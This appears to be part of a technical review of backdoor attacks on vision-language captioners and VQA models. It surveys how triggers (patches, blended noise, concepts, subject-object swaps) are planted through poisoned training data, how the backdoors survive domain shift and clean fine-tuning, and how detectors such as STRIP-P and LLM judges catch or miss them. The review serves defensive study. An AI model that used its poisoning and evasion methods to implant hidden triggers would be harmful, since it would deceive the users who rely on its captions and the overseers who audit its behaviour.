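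*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) examines CLIP classifiers that an outside firm has adapted by prompt tuning, which trains a small set of prompt vectors and leaves the encoders unchanged. The method correctly classified 47 of 50 models as clean or backdoored. Checks on the encoder would miss this kind of backdoor, but a captioner that reuses only the encoder shouldn't inherit it.

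Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's defence, CLIPGuard, does deal with the image encoder, but it works on each incoming picture and doesn't determine whether the encoder is safe to reuse. It divides the picture into a grid, covers one cell at a time and measures how much CLIP's vector changes. Covering a small trigger that controls the vector should cause an unusually large change. CLIPGuard then outlines the suspicious regions more precisely and fills them with plausible background.

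Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested the defense on two ten-class data sets, classifying images by using CLIP to compare them with captions and by training simple classifiers on CLIP's vectors. On STL-10, the defense reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) of four older attacks from 98.4% to 3.2%, but also reduced accuracy on clean images from 90.0% to 84.0%. They did not test image retrieval or text generation.

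Painting over part of an image could harm a captioner more than a classifier. A classifier can still recognise a dog after CLIPGuard has painted over the ball beside it, but a captioner would leave out the ball or describe whatever replaced it. BadVision's trigger also covers the entire picture, so there is no small region to remove. CLIPGuard reduced the ASR of a Blended trigger to 6.2% on STL-10, which suggests that it can sometimes work against wider patterns, but it was not tested against BadVision.

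## Does a backdoor survive new data, a new task or further training?

TrojVLM worked on both captioning and VQA, but its experiments don't show that a backdoor can move from one task to the other. TrojVLM fine-tuned BLIP-2 separately for each data set and task and put a new backdoor into each model, as Lyu also describes.

To show that a single backdoor persists, researchers have to plant it once, change the pictures, the task or the weights, and then test it again without adding more poisoned data.

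### Planting a backdoor with the wrong photographs

Lyu and colleagues designed VLOOD for an attacker who lacks the original training data. For captioning, they trained on COCO and tested on Flickr8k and Flickr30k. They also trained on Flickr8k and tested on COCO. For VQA, they used OK-VQA and VQAv2, training on each and testing on the other.

BadNet and Blended kept near-perfect ASRs under this mismatch, but their captions got worse. VLOOD therefore adds terms to the training loss that protect the model's normal behaviour. The first term penalises the new model when its next-word probabilities on clean images differ from the original model's. Suppose the original model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "puppy" 0.3. If the caption in the attacker's data uses "dog", ordinary training pushes "dog" towards 1 and everything else towards 0. The extra term pulls "puppy" back towards 0.3, which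 preserves knowledge that the attacker's small data set doesn't contain.

A second loss term applies to triggered images and compares the embeddings of the predicted and correct words, as TrojVLM's extra loss does. VLOOD also adjusts the balance between clean and poisoned examples as training proceeds, so that neither dominates the weight updates.

VLOOD's ASR was close to 100% too, and its captions of clean images stayed much closer to the original model's than BadNet's did.

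However, the data mismatch is smaller than the term "out-of-distribution" suggests. COCO, Flickr8k and Flickr30k all consist of everyday photographs from Flickr, with captions by paid annotators. OK-VQA and VQAv2 both take their pictures from COCO, so in the VQA experiments mainly the questions change. These results provide little evidence about whether a backdoor planted with everyday photographs would work on X-rays.

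### Paintings in training, photographs in use

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, tested a much larger change. They attacked OpenFlamingo, a VLM with a CLIP encoder, by fine-tuning the layers that connect images and text. The attacker's captions mentioned a banana that wasn't in the picture, such as "A banana is placed unexpectedly on the ground" for a skiing scene.

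Stable Diffusion, an image generator, restyled the attacker's training pictures at a strength that kept some features of each original. This produced two sets: Expressionism, with vivid colours and visible brushwork, and Realism, with cold, muted colours and fine detail. The test pictures were always ordinary photographs from COCO and Flickr30k.

They compared six image triggers. BadNets placed a 16×16 patch of random noise at a random position, and Blended laid random noise over the whole image at a ratio of 0.2. LowFrequency added a smooth pattern, WaNet bent the image slightly, and InputAware generated a different pattern for each image. DualKey adapted the two-trigger attack of Walmer and colleagues.

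The paper's supplement also reports results for training sets that mixed restyled pictures with originals. The table gives the ASR on COCO photographs at each share of restyled pictures. The 20% column serves as a baseline because most of the pictures in that training set are still originals.

| Trigger | Expressionism, 20% | 98% | 100% | Realism, 20% | 98% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5 | 87.6 | 7.7 | 99.5 | 44.5 | 14.3 |
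| Blended | 99.5 | 97.9 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| LowFrequency | 90.5 | 76.7 | 51.5 | 90.5 | 66.9 | 1.0 |
| WaNet | 83.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 88.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| InputAware | 55.1 | 33.3 | 32.7 | 54.9 | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| DualKey | 1.2 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 29.1 | 1.2 | 39.9 |

The Blended attack remained about as effective, but BadNets went from nearly perfect to nearly useless. The BadNets model's captions for clean COCO images were only slightly worse, with a CIDEr score of 88.7 when 20% of the pictures were expressionist and 83.0 when all of them were.

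For BadNets with expressionist pictures, most of the drop in ASR came when the share of originals among the training pictures fell from 2% to zero. At 2%, the ASR was still 87.6%. The poisoning rate was 5%, so if the poison was spread evenly, only about one training example in a thousand was an ordinary photograph with a patch. An attacker who knows roughly what the user's pictures look like could easily supply that many. How much mismatch the patch can survive depends on the style, though. With realist pictures, the ASR was 14.3% with no originals, 44.5% with 2% and 86.0% with 10%.

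The patch also worked with a larger and more varied training set. Liang and colleagues assembled 350,000 examples from several sources, with deliberate shifts in pictures and text. On COCO, BadNets had an ASR of 81.3% when they poisoned 0.2% of the data and 99.9% when they poisoned 1%.

I would set the DualKey results aside. Its ASR rises from 1.2% to 97.4% as the training pictures become *less* like the test photographs, and with realist pictures it jumps between 1.2% and 91.2% without any pattern. DualKey's success with expressionist pictures looks more like instability between training runs than the unusually good generalisation the paper describes.

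### Why did the patch fail?

Liang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a trigger generalises better if its pattern is distinctive and doesn't depend on a particular image or model. This fits WaNet, which warps the existing image and has no pattern of its own. It fits BadNets less well, because a patch of random noise is as independent of the image as noise covering the whole image.

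Their second explanation is that the trigger competes with the rest of the picture for influence over the output. Heat maps of the BadNets models support this. The patch worked on pictures in the style used for training, but on ordinary photographs the model's attention shifted from the patch to the surrounding objects. So the models had learned the backdoor, but they had learned it as a reaction to a patch in a painting, and a photograph was different enough to weaken that reaction.

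Size might explain the difference between BadNets and Blended, since Blended's full-screen pattern leaves no part of the image unaltered to compete with the trigger. Texture might also explain it, because a noisy patch would stand out more in training than in use if the restyled pictures are smoother than photographs. Varying the patch's size while keeping the style fixed would help separate these explanations, but the published experiments don't do this.

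The effect also depends on the model. For comparisons between models, the paper uses a score called ASR-G, which is meant to be the share of an attack's success that survives the shift:

$$\text{ASR-G} = \min\left(\frac{\text{ASR after the shift}}{\text{ASR before the shift}},\ 1\right).$$

The formula printed in the paper subtracts the two rates in the opposite order, which would give a perfect score to an attack that stopped working. The published scores match the version above. On BLIP-2, BadNets scored 0.94 for one style and 0.01 for the other. The table's headings for the two styles appear to be swapped, so it isn't certain which score belongs to which style. Blended scored 0.98 for both. The team's own attack replaces the patch with yellow ovals in important parts of the picture. It raised the average score over three models from 0.32 to 0.68, still well below Blended's 0.99.

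Changing the text weakened image triggers much less than changing the images did. Liang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the training answers, either condensing them to at most 20 words or adding at least 100. On Flickr30k, WaNet had an ASR above 96% in both cases, compared with under 1% after either change of image style. Only InputAware did badly, with an ASR of 78.8% for long answers and 26.1% for short ones.

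Text triggers showed a similar pattern when the questions changed. Strings of unusual symbols kept an ASR above 99% on Flickr30k, whether the training questions were longer or shorter than usual. Rewriting the question in the style of Shakespeare, another trigger, reached only 13.4% and 23.5% in the two cases. Rephrasing the training questions probably interferes with that trigger because the trigger is itself a way of phrasing the question.

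### From one task to another

The closest experiment to a change of task comes from an overlapping team. In *VL-Trojan*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor with examples from Spot the Difference, in which a model describes what has changed between two pictures, and then tested it on captioning. They report an ASR of 99.82% with 116 poisoned examples.

As in the *BackdoorVLM* tests, the patch is optimised to produce a distinctive response in the encoder. This should help the backdoor transfer, because the signal depends on the frozen encoder and not on the question. But both tasks ask for a description in whole sentences, so moving from captions to one-word answers would be a harder test.

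A literature search found no experiment that plants a backdoor using only captions and then tests the same weights on VQA, or the reverse. Such an experiment would take few resources. In LLaVA, the connector receives the picture but not the prompt, so a triggered picture produces the same vectors whether the user asks for a caption or an answer. If the attacker trained only the connector, a researcher could test the backdoor on the other task just by changing the prompt.

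I expect a captioning backdoor to have partial success in visual question answering (VQA). The vectors that make the language model write "i have successfully attacked this model, lol" after a request for a caption would still be present, but the prompt would also contain an instruction to answer briefly. If the attacker also trained the language model, the model could have learned to produce the phrase only after a captioning prompt, and the backdoor might not appear in VQA at all.

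A poisoned encoder does affect both tasks at once. In the untargeted version of BadVision, Liu and Zhang used one altered encoder for every task, and the trigger cut LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 from 77.6% to 0.5% and ruined its captions. But this attack destroys the visual information that every task needs, so it doesn't show that an attacker's chosen sentence would carry over from one task to another.

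### After more training on clean data

People who download a captioner often fine-tune it on their own pictures, which is the most realistic threat to a backdoor. For image-to-text models, almost all the evidence on whether a backdoor survives this comes from studies that used clean training as a defence.

In *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, clean fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of six earlier attacks on LLaVA-1.5, including BadNet, Blended, TrojVLM and VLOOD, from at least 99% to at most 4.2%. This suggests ordinary fine-tuning could remove a backdoor by accident.

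*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* found that some attacks still succeeded after clean fine-tuning. It compared the weight changes in backdoored and clean connectors and identified a few directions that only the backdoored ones used. Removing these directions brought the ASR to about zero, so they are necessary for the backdoor. Clean fine-tuning left at least 93% of the weight change along them (measured by its squared size).

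The two findings may be compatible. When the researchers kept only the backdoor's directions and discarded the rest of the weight change, the ASR was low. The backdoor therefore depends on the surrounding weights, and clean training could disable it by changing those weights while leaving the backdoor's directions almost intact. If so, an ASR of zero wouldn't prove that the backdoor was gone, and a few more poisoned examples might restore it. To test this, researchers could compare the number of poisoned examples needed to restore the backdoor with the number needed to plant a new one.

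More direct tests of whether backdoors survive come from robotics. Vision-language-action models take an image and an instruction and output robot movements instead of text. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), the attack on such a model succeeded in 86.4% of triggered trials. This fell to 77.4% after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean data, and to 73.4% after 5,000 steps.

The robot's success rate on normal tasks without the trigger also fell, from 95.2% before the extra training to 90.2% after 5,000 steps. The paper attributes part of the attack's decline to this general loss of skill, since a less capable robot also fails more often at the attacker's task. As a rough check, if the attack had declined in proportion to normal performance, its success rate would have fallen to $86.4 \times 90.2/95.2 \approx 81.9\%$. The loss of skill would then explain about 4.5 of the 13 points, and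 the other 8.5 would reflect a weaker backdoor. After 1,000 steps, normal performance was still 94.6%, so loss of skill can explain hardly any of the attack's decline by then.

An attacker can also plan for later training. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) identifies the parts of a robot model that change least during a user's fine-tuning and puts the backdoor there. After clean fine-tuning, the attack's average ASR on a set of simulated tasks was 95.3%, compared with 31.7% for an earlier attack. In a VLM, the vision encoder is an obvious equivalent because users often leave it frozen. Fine-tuning then can't erase a backdoor in the encoder's weights, although it can change how the connector and the language model respond to the encoder's vectors.

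The table puts the main results side by side. For data and task shifts, "before" means an ASR under matching or nearly matching conditions.

| What changed | What stayed fixed | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures, from 20% to 100% expressionist (Liang and colleagues, BadNets) | Task, model, test photographs | 99.5 | 7.7 |
| The same change, with Blended | Task, model, test photographs | 99.5 | 99.2 |
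| Task, from Spot the Difference to captioning (*VL-Trojan*) | Weights | – | 99.8 |
| Weights, by clean fine-tuning as a defence (*Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack*, six attacks) | Captioning task | 99.1–100 | 0–4.2 |
| Weights, by 5,000 clean steps on a robot model (*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*) | Robot task | 86.4 | 73.4 |
| Task, from captioning to VQA or the reverse | Weights | No experiment found | No experiment found |
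| Weights, by a user's clean LoRA tuning of a captioner | Trigger and target text | No experiment found | No experiment found |
| Connector, replaced and retrained on clean data | Backdoored encoder | No experiment found | No experiment found |

### What a lower success rate can mean

Even a direct experiment would need careful scoring. In an invented example, a captioner has a backdoor that inserts "i have successfully attacked this model, lol", and a user fine-tunes it on clean questions with short answers. A researcher shows it 100 triggered photographs before and after the fine-tuning.

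| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the exact phrase | 98 | 20 |
| Contains only a fragment, such as "successfully attacked" | 0 | 45 |
| Ordinary caption or answer | 2 | 35 |

The exact-match test overstates how much of the backdoor the model has forgotten. By that test, the ASR falls from 98% to 20%, a loss of 78 cases. In 45 of them, the model still reacts to the trigger but writes only a fragment, because the new training taught it to shorten every answer. If fragments count as successes, the ASR falls only to 65%, so the trigger has stopped working in at most 33 cases.

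The choice of test can also make a backdoor appear weaker when the model's outputs haven't changed. If one study counts fragments of the target phrase as successes and reports 65%, a second study that requires the exact phrase will report 20% for the same outputs. Someone who compares the two papers would see a loss of 45 points.

The researcher can separate these causes by applying both tests to both sets of outputs, and by giving the fine-tuned model its old captioning prompt and letting it write a full sentence. If the whole phrase returns, the new answer format was suppressing it. The researcher also needs to test clean photographs, because a model that writes "successfully attacked" without the trigger has a damaged vocabulary rather than a surviving backdoor.

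## Captions that are false in one detail

Some attacks make the model produce a fluent, mostly true caption in which one object, relation or concept is wrong or missing. They leave no fixed phrase, which would be easy to search for even after later training had broken it into fragments. Fan and colleagues made small captioners describe dogs as cats, and *BackdoorVLM* did the same on VLMs with cars and bananas. This kind of damage has no close counterpart in classification, because a single label can't be mostly true.

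### Exchanging the subject and the object

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenSwap*, trained VLMs to swap the subject and direct object of a caption when the trigger is present. "A man is chasing a dog across the field" would become "a dog is chasing a man across the field". The caption is still grammatical, and both the man and the dog are in the picture. The swapped words differ from one picture to the next, so the attacker has no fixed target text.

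They chose 3,000 captions that have a subject and a direct object and by default poisoned half of them, with a patch of random noise as the trigger. Each poisoned picture also appeared in the training set without the patch and with its true caption, as in Fan and colleagues' attack. The full attack gives the two swapped words extra weight during training. The table compares the full attack with ordinary training on the same data.

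| Model | Flickr8k ASR, ordinary (%) | Flickr8k ASR, weighted (%) | COCO ASR, ordinary (%) | COCO ASR, weighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 81.3 | 91.4 | 39.1 | 75.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 79.7 | 89.1 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6 | 89.1 | 68.0 | 74.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 85.9 | 85.2 | 64.8 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.6 | 85.9 | 42.9 | 60.0 |

With the full attack, none of these models swapped anything on clean images. Apart from Qwen's, the rates are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each test used 128 pictures. If so, one picture changes the rate by 0.8 points and the margin of error is around six points, so the difference for the larger LLaVA on Flickr8k could easily be chance, while the 36-point gap for BLIP-2 on COCO is too large to be chance.

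Triggers from the classification literature also work with this target. On BLIP-2 and Flickr8k, ordinary training with swapped captions gave an ASR of 82.0% for a Blended noise pattern, 75.0% for Hello Kitty and 69.5% for the SIG wave. These results all came from poisoning half the examples. When Zhang and colleagues poisoned only 10%, even the full attack's ASR fell from 91.4% to 75.0%.

The attack also works on visual question answering, at least for a subset of questions selected for their clear subject-object structure. On VQAv2, the attack success rate was 84.8%, and the VQA score fell from 61.9 on clean images to 10.7 on triggered ones.

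### Why a swap might be easy to learn

Their explanation starts from a known weakness of CLIP and similar encoders, which record the objects in a picture much better than the relations between them. Suppose $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the features of two objects, and $r(A,B)$ describes what A is doing to B. Zhang and colleagues model the picture's vector as

$$v(A,B) \approx u_A + u_B + \varepsilon\, r(A,B),$$

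where $\varepsilon$ is small. Addition ignores order, so exchanging A and B changes only the last term. The swapped caption therefore fits the vector almost as well as the true one does, and the model needs less retraining to produce it than to produce an unrelated sentence.

They support this with pairs of pictures that differ only in which of two objects is on the left. The encoder's vectors for such pairs had an average similarity of 0.995. When they edited a man into a woman and left everything else the same, the similarity was only 0.317. The second figure seems too low, because Liu and Zhang measured about 0.23 between ordinary photographs and an unrelated target picture, and an edit that changed only the person should stay much closer to the original. The argument is also based on one vector per picture, whereas LLaVA's connector receives several hundred, most of them tied to a particular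 place in the picture.

In another test they replaced every photograph with a black image, and the model did not learn to swap at all. They conclude that the attack depends on the encoder's information about the scene. However, the black-image test used a different task, in which the prompt supplied the subject, verb and object. The 89.06% they compare it with matches their Flickr8k captioning result, not the COCO result they cite, which was 74.2%. The encoder's weakness is a plausible reason for the attack's success, but this comparison doesn't establish it.

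### One caption under three tests

For example, the human caption for an image might be "a man is chasing a dog across the field". The backdoored model outputs "a dog is chasing a man across the field", while a model without the backdoor outputs "a man runs after a dog in a field".

Exact matching can't reliably distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one. There is no attacker's phrase to search for, and both models pass a check that the caption mentions a man and a dog. Requiring the whole caption to match the human-written one rejects the caption with the swapped detail, but it also rejects accurate paraphrases.

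CIDEr compares runs of one, two, three and four words separately and averages the four similarities. The table uses a simplified version that weights every run equally and uses only one human caption. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Length of run | Swapped caption | Honest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 2 words | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 words | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 4 words | 0.00 | 0.00 |
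| Average | 0.51 | 0.24 |

The swap cuts the CIDEr score in half. But the false caption still scores twice as high as the true paraphrase, so a tester can't use a low score to identify which model is producing false captions.

Zhang and colleagues don't report CIDEr, but they report ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and ROUGE-L, which also depends on their order. For BLIP-2 on Flickr8k, ROUGE-1 was 45.5 on clean images and 44.1 on triggered ones, while ROUGE-L fell from 41.7 to 34.7. One would expect this pattern if the model used the right words in the wrong places.

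A judge that sees the picture can be asked who is chasing whom. It should accept the paraphrase and reject the swap if it identifies that relation correctly.

### What the judge was told

Zhang and colleagues measured the attack success rate by giving GPT-4o-mini the picture, a human caption and the model's caption, and asking whether the subject and object had changed places. On COCO, its answers agreed with human inspection 97.3% of the time.

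They then used the same model as a detector, giving it three different amounts of help. They compared TokenSwap with TrojVLM, which inserts a phrase, and MABA, which replaces the text and which Liang and colleagues built for mismatched training data. The figures are the share of attacked captions that the judge flagged, with the share of false alarms in brackets.

| What the judge had | Inserted phrase (%) | Replaced text (%) | TokenSwap (%) |
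|---|---|---|---|
| The model's caption | 97.1 (2.9) | 100.0 (3.1) | 15.7 (2.9) |
| Also a human caption | 100.0 (7.1) | 97.1 (4.3) | 57.1 (11.4) |
| Also a description of the attack | 100.0 (0.0) | 100.0 (0.0) | 100.0 (1.7) |

For TokenSwap, giving the judge a reference caption raised detection by about 41 points, and adding a description of the attack raised it by another 43. So the judge often had the information it needed to detect the swap but did not flag it. This may be partly because its instructions were to tolerate differences in focus and wording.

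Zhang and colleagues regard the first row as the realistic one, since nobody using a captioner has a human caption to compare with. This underestimates the defender in two ways. Anyone who has read about the attack can describe it in the prompt, and anyone running a captioner has the picture. In the first row, the prompt mentions only the caption, and the judge is asked whether it sounds natural. The 15.7% therefore measures how odd the sentences sound, not how well they fit the pictures. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the most useful test, which would give the judge the picture but no human caption and ask about the roles. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, might also do better.

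False alarms would still be a problem. Suppose one picture in a thousand carries the trigger. Among 100,000 captions, the judge in the first row would catch about 16 of the 100 swapped captions and wrongly flag nearly 2,900 normal ones. If the attack inserted a phrase instead, the judge would catch about 97 of the 100, with about as many false alarms.

### A concept as the trigger, and a concept that disappears

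Shen and colleagues tested two attacks that depend on what the picture shows. In the first, the trigger is an object in the picture, such as a dog, and the target is an ordinary inserted phrase. In the second, the model stops naming a particular object, such as a cat, although the attacker's final stage of training contains no captions about cats. The table gives results for both attacks on LLaVA-1.5. The CIDEr scores measure ordinary captioning, and the ASRs aren't comparable between the two attacks.

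| Attack | Training data | CIDEr, clean model | CIDEr, attacked model | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog triggers a phrase | Flickr8k | 104.8 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| Dog triggers a phrase | Flickr30k | 92.9 | 83.8 | 95.8 |
| Dog triggers a phrase | COCO | 137.8 | 118.0 | 100.0 |
| "Cat" disappears | Flickr8k | 104.8 | 96.6 | 34.1 |
| "Cat" disappears | Flickr30k | 94.0 | 91.2 | 70.5 |
| "Cat" disappears | COCO | 137.9 | 118.5 | 98.9 |

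The first attack, which is triggered by dogs, is harder to filter out than a patch. Shen and colleagues passed the pictures through an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it with less fine detail. The attacks that used patches, blended pictures and faint perturbations failed on all three data sets, but the dog attack kept working because the dogs were still recognizable. Any filter that removed this trigger would also remove something the caption should mention. Shen and colleagues didn't try the auto-encoder on the second attack.

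Ordinary pictures set off this backdoor. The attacker poisons the 1% of pictures in which the concept is strongest, so if a buyer's photographs are similar, about 1% of them should produce "bad model with backdoor injection". A patch would never appear by accident that often. The attacker also has to control the training. On LLaVA with Flickr8k, the ASR was 0% when poisoned examples had their normal weight and reached 100% only when they counted a thousand times as much. Some concepts also worked less well than others. On BLIP-2, the ASR was 100% for "yellow" but 35.7% for "curved".

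The second attack comes closer to producing a caption with one false detail. Shen and colleagues count it as successful if a clean model mentions a cat and the attacked model, given the same picture, doesn't. That rule is generous, since a caption that says "kitten" instead of "cat" counts as a success, so they had another language model sort the successes into three kinds. Judging by the attack success rates, there were 176 test pictures.

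| Model trained on COCO | Another thing named | Synonym used | Cat left out | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, adapted to this target | 2 | 33 | 14 | 49 |
| Concept attack | 126 | 26 | 22 | 174 |

So the attack made LLaVA name something else, often a dog, in 126 of the 176 pictures, or 72%. This is still a strong result, but well below 98.9%. Most of BadNet's successes were true captions that used a different word for the cat. The comparison is also weak evidence about patches, because BadNet ran here without its trigger.

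The claim that the model never saw the target also needs a qualification, because Shen and colleagues didn't remove the target from the data for an earlier training stage, in which an added layer learns to represent visual concepts. They attribute the higher ASR on COCO to the size of the data set. But COCO also has far more cats than Flickr8k or Flickr30k, so the added layer may have learned more about cats during the earlier stage.

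The attack success rate (ASR) varied for other labels. On Flickr8k, it was 76.3% for "woman" and 50.0% for "vase". The attack can also affect words it didn't target. In the model attacked on "cat", the measured rate rose from 52% to 97% for "teddy" and from 20% to 80% for "mouse", but hardly changed for "bus". If these rates measure missing words, as the table's heading implies, a tester might notice that captions omit "teddy" before noticing that they omit "cat".

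### How many targets one model can hold

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *MTAttack*, tested how many target texts a VLM can learn without mixing them up when each has its own trigger. They trained models with one, two and four targets, and distinguished cases where the model ignores the trigger from cases where it gives the attacker's text for a different trigger. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO.

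| Trigger method | One target, ASR (%) | Four targets, right one (%) | Four targets, wrong one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 99.5 | 93.7 | 6.1 |
| SIG | 93.3 | 28.1 | 70.0 |
| VL-Trojan | 98.8 | 92.4 | 7.4 |
| MTAttack | 100.0 | 99.4 | 0.6 |

With four SIG waves, the model produced one of the attacker's texts 98% of the time but picked the right one only slightly more often than chance, because it had learned to detect a wave but not to tell the four apart. Blended patterns are easier to distinguish, at least for LLaVA, but on Qwen2.5-VL they produced the right target in 38.4% of cases and a wrong one in 45.4%. MTAttack, which optimises its triggers so that the encoder separates them, reached 98.5% on Qwen2.5-VL.

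Wang and colleagues tried no more than four, so the limit may be higher. They also did not compare against a model trained without poison, so their results show that MTAttack's captions on clean images are about as good as those of other attacked models, but not how much the attack lowers caption quality.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, removed the need for a fixed list of targets. Their poisoned examples teach the model to describe whatever small picture appears in the corner instead of the main one. After training, the attacker can choose a new target by inserting a new small picture, or a disguised pattern that the encoder represents similarly. They also trained versions of older attacks on several targets and tested them on a held-out one. MTAttack scored 100% on its training targets and 0% on the new one. Their programmable backdoor scored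 92.0% on new targets with a visible picture and 86.0% with faint noise.

In a further test, they took 200 captions from Flickr8k, generated a picture for each and turned it into a trigger. A disguised patch produced the intended caption in 89.2% of cases. Faint noise did so in 83.7% of cases when it changed pixels by at most 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, and in 53.7% when the limit was 8. Counting the possible targets is therefore not useful for this model, because the attacker is limited by what the model can describe.

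These figures overstate how precisely the attacker controls the caption. Lin and colleagues count a caption as successful if it scores at least 0.6 for similarity to the target, on a measure that compares overall meaning. "A dog is chasing a man" would probably pass when the target was "a man is chasing a dog". The attacker can choose what the caption is about, but the results don't show that he can choose who does what to whom.

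### Telling a planted error from an ordinary one

Captioners without a backdoor also make mistakes. They name objects that aren't in the picture, miss objects that are, and confuse who is doing what. In the cat test, a clean LLaVA trained on Flickr8k left out the word "cat" for 4.0% of the pictures where the reference model's caption included it. A single false caption, even a harmful one, is therefore no evidence of a backdoor.

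A large number of false captions doesn't by itself show that a backdoor works. *BackdoorVLM* retested BadToken, a 2025 attack that Shen and colleagues credit with pioneering attacks on individual tokens in VLMs, and found that the trigger raised the rate at which the model called a car a "banana" by only about five percentage points. Most of the errors also appeared without the trigger.

A tester can distinguish a backdoor error from an ordinary captioning mistake by captioning the same picture with and without the trigger, using the same prompt and decoding settings. The picture has to be the same because some pictures are much easier to misread than others. A clean model should also caption both versions, since the trigger can mislead an unpoisoned model too.

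| Model | "Cat" without the trigger | "Cat" with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 20 |
| Backdoored | 5 | 85 |

The trigger adds 80 errors in the backdoored model and 16 in the clean one, so the backdoor accounts for $80 - 16 = 64$ errors. Using only the last cell would give an ASR of 85%.

Lin and colleagues also tested a clean model on images with the triggers, which most studies don't do. It described the small picture in the corner in 43.3% of cases, almost half the backdoored model's rate, because the picture was visible. With the faint noise, the clean model's rate was 1.7%, so the backdoor caused nearly all of that attack's success.

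Comparing captions of a picture with and without the trigger is harder when the trigger is part of the scene. If the trigger is a dog, removing it should change the caption even if the model is clean. For the missing cats, Shen and colleagues compared the captions that a clean model and a backdoored model gave the same picture, which requires a clean model that can be trusted. A buyer usually has no such model and doesn't know the trigger. The buyer can crop or blur a picture and see whether the caption changes, but a clean model's caption may also change when a dog is blurred.

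## Detecting a backdoor from the text it produces

A buyer who has neither the trigger nor a trusted clean model can still look for odd behaviour in the captions. Researchers built detectors that examine the output of classifiers and text models, and some have since adapted them to VLMs. Detectors for classifiers usually depend on a short list of possible answers, which a captioner doesn't have.

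### A prediction that stays the same

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, introduced the blending test that Fan and colleagues' attack evaded, which relies on the trigger surviving the blend. They blend the suspect image with $N$ others and give each blend to the classifier, which assigns a probability $y_i$ to each of its $M$ classes. The entropy of one prediction, in bits, is

$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i,$$

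and the picture's score is the average over the $N$ blends.

With ten classes, entropy is highest when the classifier gives each class a probability of 0.1, at $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. If it gives the attacker's class 0.99 and divides the rest equally, the entropy is 0.11 bits, and it approaches zero as the probability of the attacker's class approaches 1. In one test on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, clean pictures averaged 0.97 bits over 100 blends. None of the 2,000 triggered pictures scored above 0.00000001.

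The defender has no triggered pictures to calibrate the test with, so Gao and colleagues used clean ones. They fitted a normal distribution to the clean scores and set the boundary at the value that 1% of clean pictures should fall below, which was 0.28 bits in this test. The test flagged every triggered picture, and it should wrongly flag about one clean picture in a hundred.

The formula measures how unsure the classifier is about each blend, not whether its answer changes between blends. A classifier that is certain of "ship" for one blend and "frog" for the next scores zero, just like one that is certain of the attacker's class every time. The method works because blending usually makes a clean classifier unsure.

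STRIP works less well when the trigger affects only some pictures. Gao and colleagues trained a backdoor to make a classifier label pictures from seven of the ten classes as "horse". The trigger succeeded on 98.2% of pictures from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. They concede that STRIP appears ineffective here unless the defender already has triggered examples. Fan and colleagues trained a captioner to describe dogs as cats when the trigger is present. This backdoor is similarly selective, which may be another reason STRIP missed it.

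### From entropy to perplexity

A captioner has no list of classes to sum over. Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Phantasia*, therefore replaced entropy with perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of $T$ tokens, where the language model gives token $t$ the probability $p_t$,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\right).$$

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20.

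STRIP-P, a version of STRIP, blends the picture being tested with each of five others in equal parts and computes the perplexity of the text the VLM writes for each blend. A clean picture should produce five different descriptions with varying perplexities, whereas a picture containing the trigger should produce much the same text each time, with consistently low perplexity.

The paper describes the score as the variance of these perplexities, but its printed algorithm returns their mean. The choice matters, as these invented numbers show.

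| Output for the five blends | Perplexities | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture, five different captions | 40, 95, 60, 150, 55 | 80 | 39 |
| Triggered picture, a fixed natural sentence | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Triggered picture, a fixed web address | 400, 400, 400, 400, 400 | 400 | 0 |

Testing for low variance in perplexity catches both attacks, while testing for a low mean misses the web address, which is always the same but hard to predict. The variance test can raise a false alarm when five quite different captions happen to have similar perplexities.

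Tran and Nguyen tested STRIP-P on AnyDoor and Shadowcast, and it separated nearly all triggered pictures from clean ones. In their examples, the AnyDoor model writes similar text whatever picture they blend in. They show no STRIP-P results for TrojVLM or VLOOD. Captions from those attacks still describe the picture, with the attacker's phrase inserted, so they should vary more.

The detector comparison in *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* uses a more direct score. It blends the picture with eight others and compares the words in the model's answers. The similarity of two answers is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs, and a low score is suspicious.

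The captions "two children play in a fountain" and "a dog runs on the grass" share one of their eleven distinct words, so their diversity is 0.91. The table shows what happens when the attacker's text appears in both.

| Attacker's text | Shared words | Distinct words | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 11 | 0.91 |
| "banana" inserted | 2 | 12 | 0.83 |
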